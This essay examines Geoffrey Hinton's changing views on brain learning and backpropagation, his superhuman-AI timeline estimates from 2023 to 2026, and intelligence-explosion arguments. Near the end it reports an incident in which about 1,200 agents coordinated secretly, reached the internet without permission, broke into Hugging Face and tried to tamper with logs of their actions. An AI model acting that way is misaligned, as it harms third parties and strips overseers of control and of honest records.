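Hinton has changed his mind several times about how the brain learns. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain* quotes him in 2019 as saying that the success of large networks made it "far more plausible" that the brain computes a gradient. In February 2022 he told AIhub he was beginning to think the brain probably did not use backpropagation. He was sure evolution could have built the machinery for it, since evolution can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth, but he doubted that it had.

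In 2020, Hinton helped write the best-known argument that the brain approximates backpropagation, *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020). Many connections in the cortex run backward, from higher areas to lower ones. Lillicrap and colleagues propose that these connections nudge the activity of lower neurons toward values that would have led to a better result. The difference between a neuron's activity before and after the nudge then serves as its error signal. Each connection can use this difference to change in roughly the direction of the gradient, so the brain doesn't have to send separate error signals. The paper reviews theory and earlier evidence and reports no new experiment.

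*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (2026), by Francioni, Tang and colleagues at MIT, provided experimental support. The researchers connected a few neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group of four or five neurons turned the pattern toward a target, activity in a second group turned it away, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. They recorded each neuron's cell body and its distant dendrites, the branches where much of the feedback from other brain areas arrives. Signals in the dendrites carried information about errors and rewards, and their sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to. When the researchers disrupted these signals, the mice learned less well.

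A single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain would be the same for both groups, so this is good evidence that individual neurons receive their own teaching signals. Backpropagation needs such signals, but so do several of its rivals. The neurons also controlled the screen directly, so the experiment could not show error information passing down through several layers.

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked individual connections in the motor cortex of mice that were learning to press a lever. Connections on the dendrites near the cell body grew stronger if they were active when the neuron fired. Connections on the dendrites farther out grew stronger when neighboring connections were active at the same time, whether or not the neuron fired. A single neuron therefore follows at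 least two rules. Together they might approximate a gradient, but nobody has shown that they do.

### A different principle

Song, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that the brain learns in a different order from backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the weights first, which then changes the neurons' activity. Under their proposal, called prospective configuration, the activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct outcome, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

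Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it still smells the salmon. Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, and the input and all three weights are 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden neuron to sound to 0.9. It also lowers the weight from sight to the hidden neuron to 0.9, because that weight contributed to the error. The bear now expects less sound (0.81), but also less smell (0.90), although its expectation of smell was correct.

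With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3, the value that best fits the sight, the silence and the smell together. The weight from sight then falls to 0.967 and the weight for sound to 0.956, while the weight for smell rises to 1.022 to compensate. The expected sound falls to 0.92, but the expected smell falls only to 0.99. If backpropagation took a smaller step that lowered the expected sound by the same amount, it would lower the expected smell about three times as much as prospective configuration does.

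In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation when examples were few or came one at a time, when the task changed, and when the network had to learn several tasks in turn. Animals face all of these conditions. Unlike backpropagation, prospective configuration also reproduced patterns from earlier experiments on motor learning in people and fear learning in rats. If the brain works this way, it may well use data more efficiently than backpropagation does. But the networks were small, and on a digital computer they take many steps to settle for each example.

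### How far brain-like rules scale

The best evidence for Hinton's view is that brain-like rules have usually done worse as tasks got harder, as Forward-Forward did when it moved from handwritten digits to color photographs. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, again including Hinton, tested several rules on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used networks that did not reuse the same weights across the image, since the brain has no obvious way to do that. Backpropagation classified about 29 percent of the images correctly. Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections, classified 7 percent correctly. Versions of target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors, scored below 2 percent.

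Results improve when the backward connections can learn to match the forward ones. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues gave networks simple local rules for this in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), and a 50-layer network reached an error rate of about 23 percent on ImageNet, nearly the same as with backpropagation. This removes one of the main biological objections to backpropagation. But the network still sends error signals backward through every layer, so the result shows that the brain could run something close to backpropagation and gives little evidence about whether a different kind of rule would scale.

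There is less evidence for language models, and it is less favorable to the brain-like rules. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022), Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues trained language models with a form of feedback alignment that sends the final error directly to every layer. This method could save computation, but they found no model size at which the saving made up for the loss in quality.

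Depth has recently become less of an obstacle. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks of up to 128 layers with predictive coding, a method that lets activity settle before the weights change, as in prospective configuration. Earlier versions struggled with far fewer layers. The tasks used simple image sets such as MNIST, however, so the result doesn't show that the method can handle harder problems. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), Al Mubasher and Awad survey the field and conclude that the largest networks still depend on backpropagation or its close relatives.

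They also give a reason not to read too much into these experiments. The chips that train today's models are very good at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which backpropagation needs, and poor at the scattered local updates of brain-like rules. Researchers have also spent decades tuning network designs for backpropagation. The experiments therefore show which method works best on digital hardware, not how well the brain's own rule works in the brain, which runs a network of 100 trillion connections.

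### If the brain does approximate backpropagation

In that case, Hinton's second reason would be much weaker. Brains and models would learn in much the same way, and models would know more facts because they read more and have to compress what they read. He could still say that the brain's approximation is cruder, since Bartunov and colleagues showed how much a poor approximation can hurt performance. But he would have to drop the claim that backpropagation is exclusive to digital machines, because the brain would be running a version of it on analog hardware.

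His timeline would not necessarily get longer. It had been long partly because nobody knew how the brain learned, but if the brain uses a relative of backpropagation, engineers already have the main part of its method. If it uses something better, they may be able to copy that too and combine it with weight sharing. At the CBMM panel, Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, thought neuroscience might offer one to three more big ideas. Hinton's old estimate would gain the most support if the brain learned far more from each experience by using a rule that engineers could not discover or run on digital machines. Prospective configuration does not fit that description, since Song and colleagues simulated it on ordinary computers.

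## Hinton's estimates of when superhuman AI will arrive, 2023 to 2026

Hinton has given many estimates since he changed his mind, and they are hard to compare because he was not always predicting the same thing. CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023) quotes him on "general purpose AI," which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. In a May 2023 Twitter post, he predicted when AI would become smarter than people. In another CBS interview in April 2025, his prediction was about superintelligence, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*.

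At the New York conference that Lichtenberg covered, Hinton compared AI with the best mathematicians and with Einstein. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his remark to the Guardian in October 2026 about how long people have to prepare. In November Hinton told the Telegraph when AI might become smarter than people, and *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) repeated the estimate in Danish.

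| Date | What Hinton was predicting | His estimate | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less (before: 20 to 50) | By 2043 | CBS News |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 | Hinton on Twitter |
| 2024 | AI smarter than people | Even odds within 20 years | Even odds by 2044 | Press reports |
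| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044, with a good chance by 2035 | PPC Land |
| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade | By 2036 | Lichtenberg |
| May 2026 | AI on a level with Einstein | Within about 20 years | By about 2046 | Lichtenberg |
| October 2026 | Time left to adapt to "alien beings" | "A couple of years" | Until about 2028 | Constantin |
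| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Maybe within 10 years | By 2036 | Sanganee |

### How far the dates have moved

Hinton's estimates changed most in the spring of 2023, when he cut them by more than half. He had previously estimated 20 to 50 years for general-purpose AI and 30 to 50 years or more for AI smarter than people.

Most of the later change in Hinton's estimates reflects only the passing of time. His 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043, and his 2025 estimate of 4 to 19 years meant 2029 to 2044. The dates moved a year later, so the 2025 estimate isn't the significant acceleration PPC Land calls it, though a one-year difference means nothing in an estimate this vague.

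Even the remark that there was a good chance of 10 years or less, like his latest estimate, is something Hinton could have said without changing his mind after May 2023. If in May 2023 he thought every year from 2028 to 2043 equally likely, which he never said, the chance of arrival by April 2035 would have been 7 years out of 15, or 47 percent. The chance by November 2036, the date implied by his latest estimate, would have been 57 percent. The even odds he gave in 2024 were, if anything, more cautious than his first estimate, because they left a 50 percent chance that AI would take longer than 20 years.

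The estimates also do not fit together very well. Hinton sees a good chance of superintelligence by 2035 but allows until 2046 for an AI as good at physics as Einstein. This is odd, because an AI much more capable than people at nearly everything would be at least that good at physics. Hinton gives these figures in conversation, in round numbers, and they are too rough to analyze closely.

Hinton's view appears to have changed in late 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he conceded that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, according to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026). The other speaker was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might be smarter than them within 10 years, but Christiano was talking about the next 18 months, which he found frightening. Eighteen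 months from November 2026 is May 2028, five years after Hinton's Twitter post and therefore the earliest date in his original range. Hinton had always allowed for that date, but now someone whose judgment he respected was treating it as a serious forecast.

Some headlines that week gave the figure as three years, but that number came from a different claim by Christiano, who told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

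Hinton's shortest figures are deadlines for governments to act. After a briefing for senators in September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). That is consistent with expecting superintelligence in 10 years, since laws take years to pass and have to be in place before it arrives. The "couple of years to adapt" is a similar deadline.

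Hinton's probabilities of catastrophe concern what AI will do, not when it will arrive. Most of his statements put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but the headline of an El País interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), gives a 1 percent chance that AI "will destroy us."

### From the argument to a date

The comparison of digital and biological intelligence gives a reason to think that machines can surpass people, but it doesn't include a rate of progress. Its premises about copying and sharing were already true in 1986, when Hinton helped introduce backpropagation. The argument was nearly as good then, so it gives no basis for expecting superintelligence in 2028 rather than 2043.

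It did remove a reason to expect a long wait, since engineers no longer had to discover how the brain learns first. But that only made an early date possible. To estimate a date, Hinton also needed to know how far the models were from superhuman AI and how fast they were improving.

Hinton argued that the models of 2023 knew far more than a person, though they had only about a hundredth as many connections as the brain. If he was right, a model might overtake people long before it was as big as a brain. Models that grew tenfold every three years would match the brain's size in 2029, but that year would then have no special importance for predicting when superhuman AI will arrive.

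So Hinton had to base the date on the progress he had seen, such as PaLM explaining jokes and GPT-4 knowing more than any person. In 2023 this was weak evidence for a forecast, because he had only a few striking examples and no measure of general ability to extrapolate. One would expect a wide range from such evidence, and the upper end of his was four times the lower end. In the same Twitter post, he said he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

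### Agents and automated research

By April 2025, Hinton was also talking about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. He told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he thought, and that agents were more dangerous than AI that only answers questions because "they can do things in the world." This is a reason to worry more about a given level of intelligence, but it does not by itself bring superintelligence closer. Agents can also do AI research, however, which might bring it closer.

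Hinton had already raised this possibility in the March 2023 interview, and by 2026 companies were measuring it. On October 3, he wrote on X that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to think it might happen soon, according to 董's report for a Chinese financial news site, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. In November, Kennedy (2026) wrote in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton thought AI was close to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

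The fullest statement of this case is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper Hinton wrote with 21 others. It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, which would compress years of advances into months or less. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, Hinton's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and all the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

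Chan and colleagues have the kind of data that Hinton lacked in 2023. Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. In 2023, AI systems could do research tasks lasting seconds, and they can now do ones that take experts hours to days. Their paper cites tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

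Such an extrapolation takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the longest task a model could do was 30 seconds in March 2023 and 16 working hours in September 2026. The length then doubled about 11 times in 42 months, or roughly once every four months. Five more doublings give

16 × 2⁵ = 512 hours

This is about three months of full-time work, and at the same pace AI would reach that level in the spring of 2028. The weak point is the assumption that test tasks represent real research. Chan and colleagues warn that success on benchmarks may not make researchers more productive, and note that GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

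### The intelligence explosion

In the proposed explosion, AI systems do more and more of the research, and this larger, faster workforce builds better AI systems, which expand the workforce again. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that because AI systems "can be copied and run in parallel," automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who work on the most advanced AI today. Hinton's argument of 2023 also started from the fact that AI systems can be copied, but he had been impressed by what the copies can learn together, while the proposed explosion depends on the work they can do.

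Unlike the earlier argument, this one contains a rate, which depends on r, the returns to research effort. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and r measures whether a growing automated workforce can offset this. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

A simple model shows how much depends on r. Assume that AI does all the research, that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the workforce, and that twice as many researchers would at first work twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

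2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5 the factor is 0.79. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.2 and the third 2.5, and after ten doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. With r = 1.2 this takes nearly three years, and with r = 1.9 about 13 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last and there is no explosion.

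Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The assumption that nothing else gets in the way is a big one. AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas, and making more copies of them would not supply more chips. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they have to, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, regardless of the number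 of researchers. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, but it is unclear how far this would go.

Data may be a smaller problem in AI research than elsewhere, since an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it works better. In biology it would often have to wait for a slow experiment. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues have no data on which ones or how much they would delay the rest. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion but are probably approaching it.

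The paper therefore gives a much better reason for an early date than Hinton had in 2023, though estimating when the loop would start still depends on an observed trend. It isn't Hinton's own forecast. He was one of 22 authors, the 2028 extrapolation is about research projects and not superintelligence, and six weeks after publication his own estimate was still maybe within 10 years. That is a long time for someone confident of an explosion soon after 2028, so he presumably gives the obstacles real weight.

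### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiology. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programs were offering a record 1,208 training positions in radiology, even though regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for the field. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also plan scans, talk to patients and advise other doctors.

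Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is fair as far as the technology goes, but his advice to stop training radiologists was about the whole job, and following it would have made a shortage worse. He had inferred what would happen in hospitals from what a program could do in a test. This mistake would matter less for superintelligence, because an AI that was better than people at nearly everything could do the rest of a radiologist's job too. It is still a reason to expect a delay between a new ability and its effects.

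Hinton was too optimistic about a narrow medical task, but around the same time he expected computers to take longer to understand language, and jokes in particular, than they did. Because he has erred in both directions, his record gives no simple way to correct his current estimates.

Hinton's forecast about mathematics now looks too slow, if anything. On November 20, 2026, six months after he gave AI a decade to outdo the best mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On November 21, after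 several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The forecast has not quite come true, because a mathematician and an AI did this together, and the best mathematicians also invent theories and choose which problems are worth solving. But AI is much closer to fulfilling it than a ten-year timeline would suggest. In mathematics, an AI can also test its own conjectures and learn from the failures, so the result is weaker evidence of how soon AI will surpass people in work where answers are harder to check.

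In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Hinton on a New York Times podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong." He called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction "not grounded on science." Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all ..."

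He was referring to an incident that Chan and colleagues also describe. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Huang's claim is false as he put it, because Hinton spent decades correctly predicting that large neural networks would work when most of his field thought they would not. But Huang's point about science remains unanswered. The incident shows that agents can escape control, not how likely they are to kill everyone, and the bus comparison only works if the risk is about 10 percent, which Huang disputes. Nobody can yet say that Hinton was wrong about when superhuman AI will arrive, because the range he gave in May 2023 does not begin until 2028.
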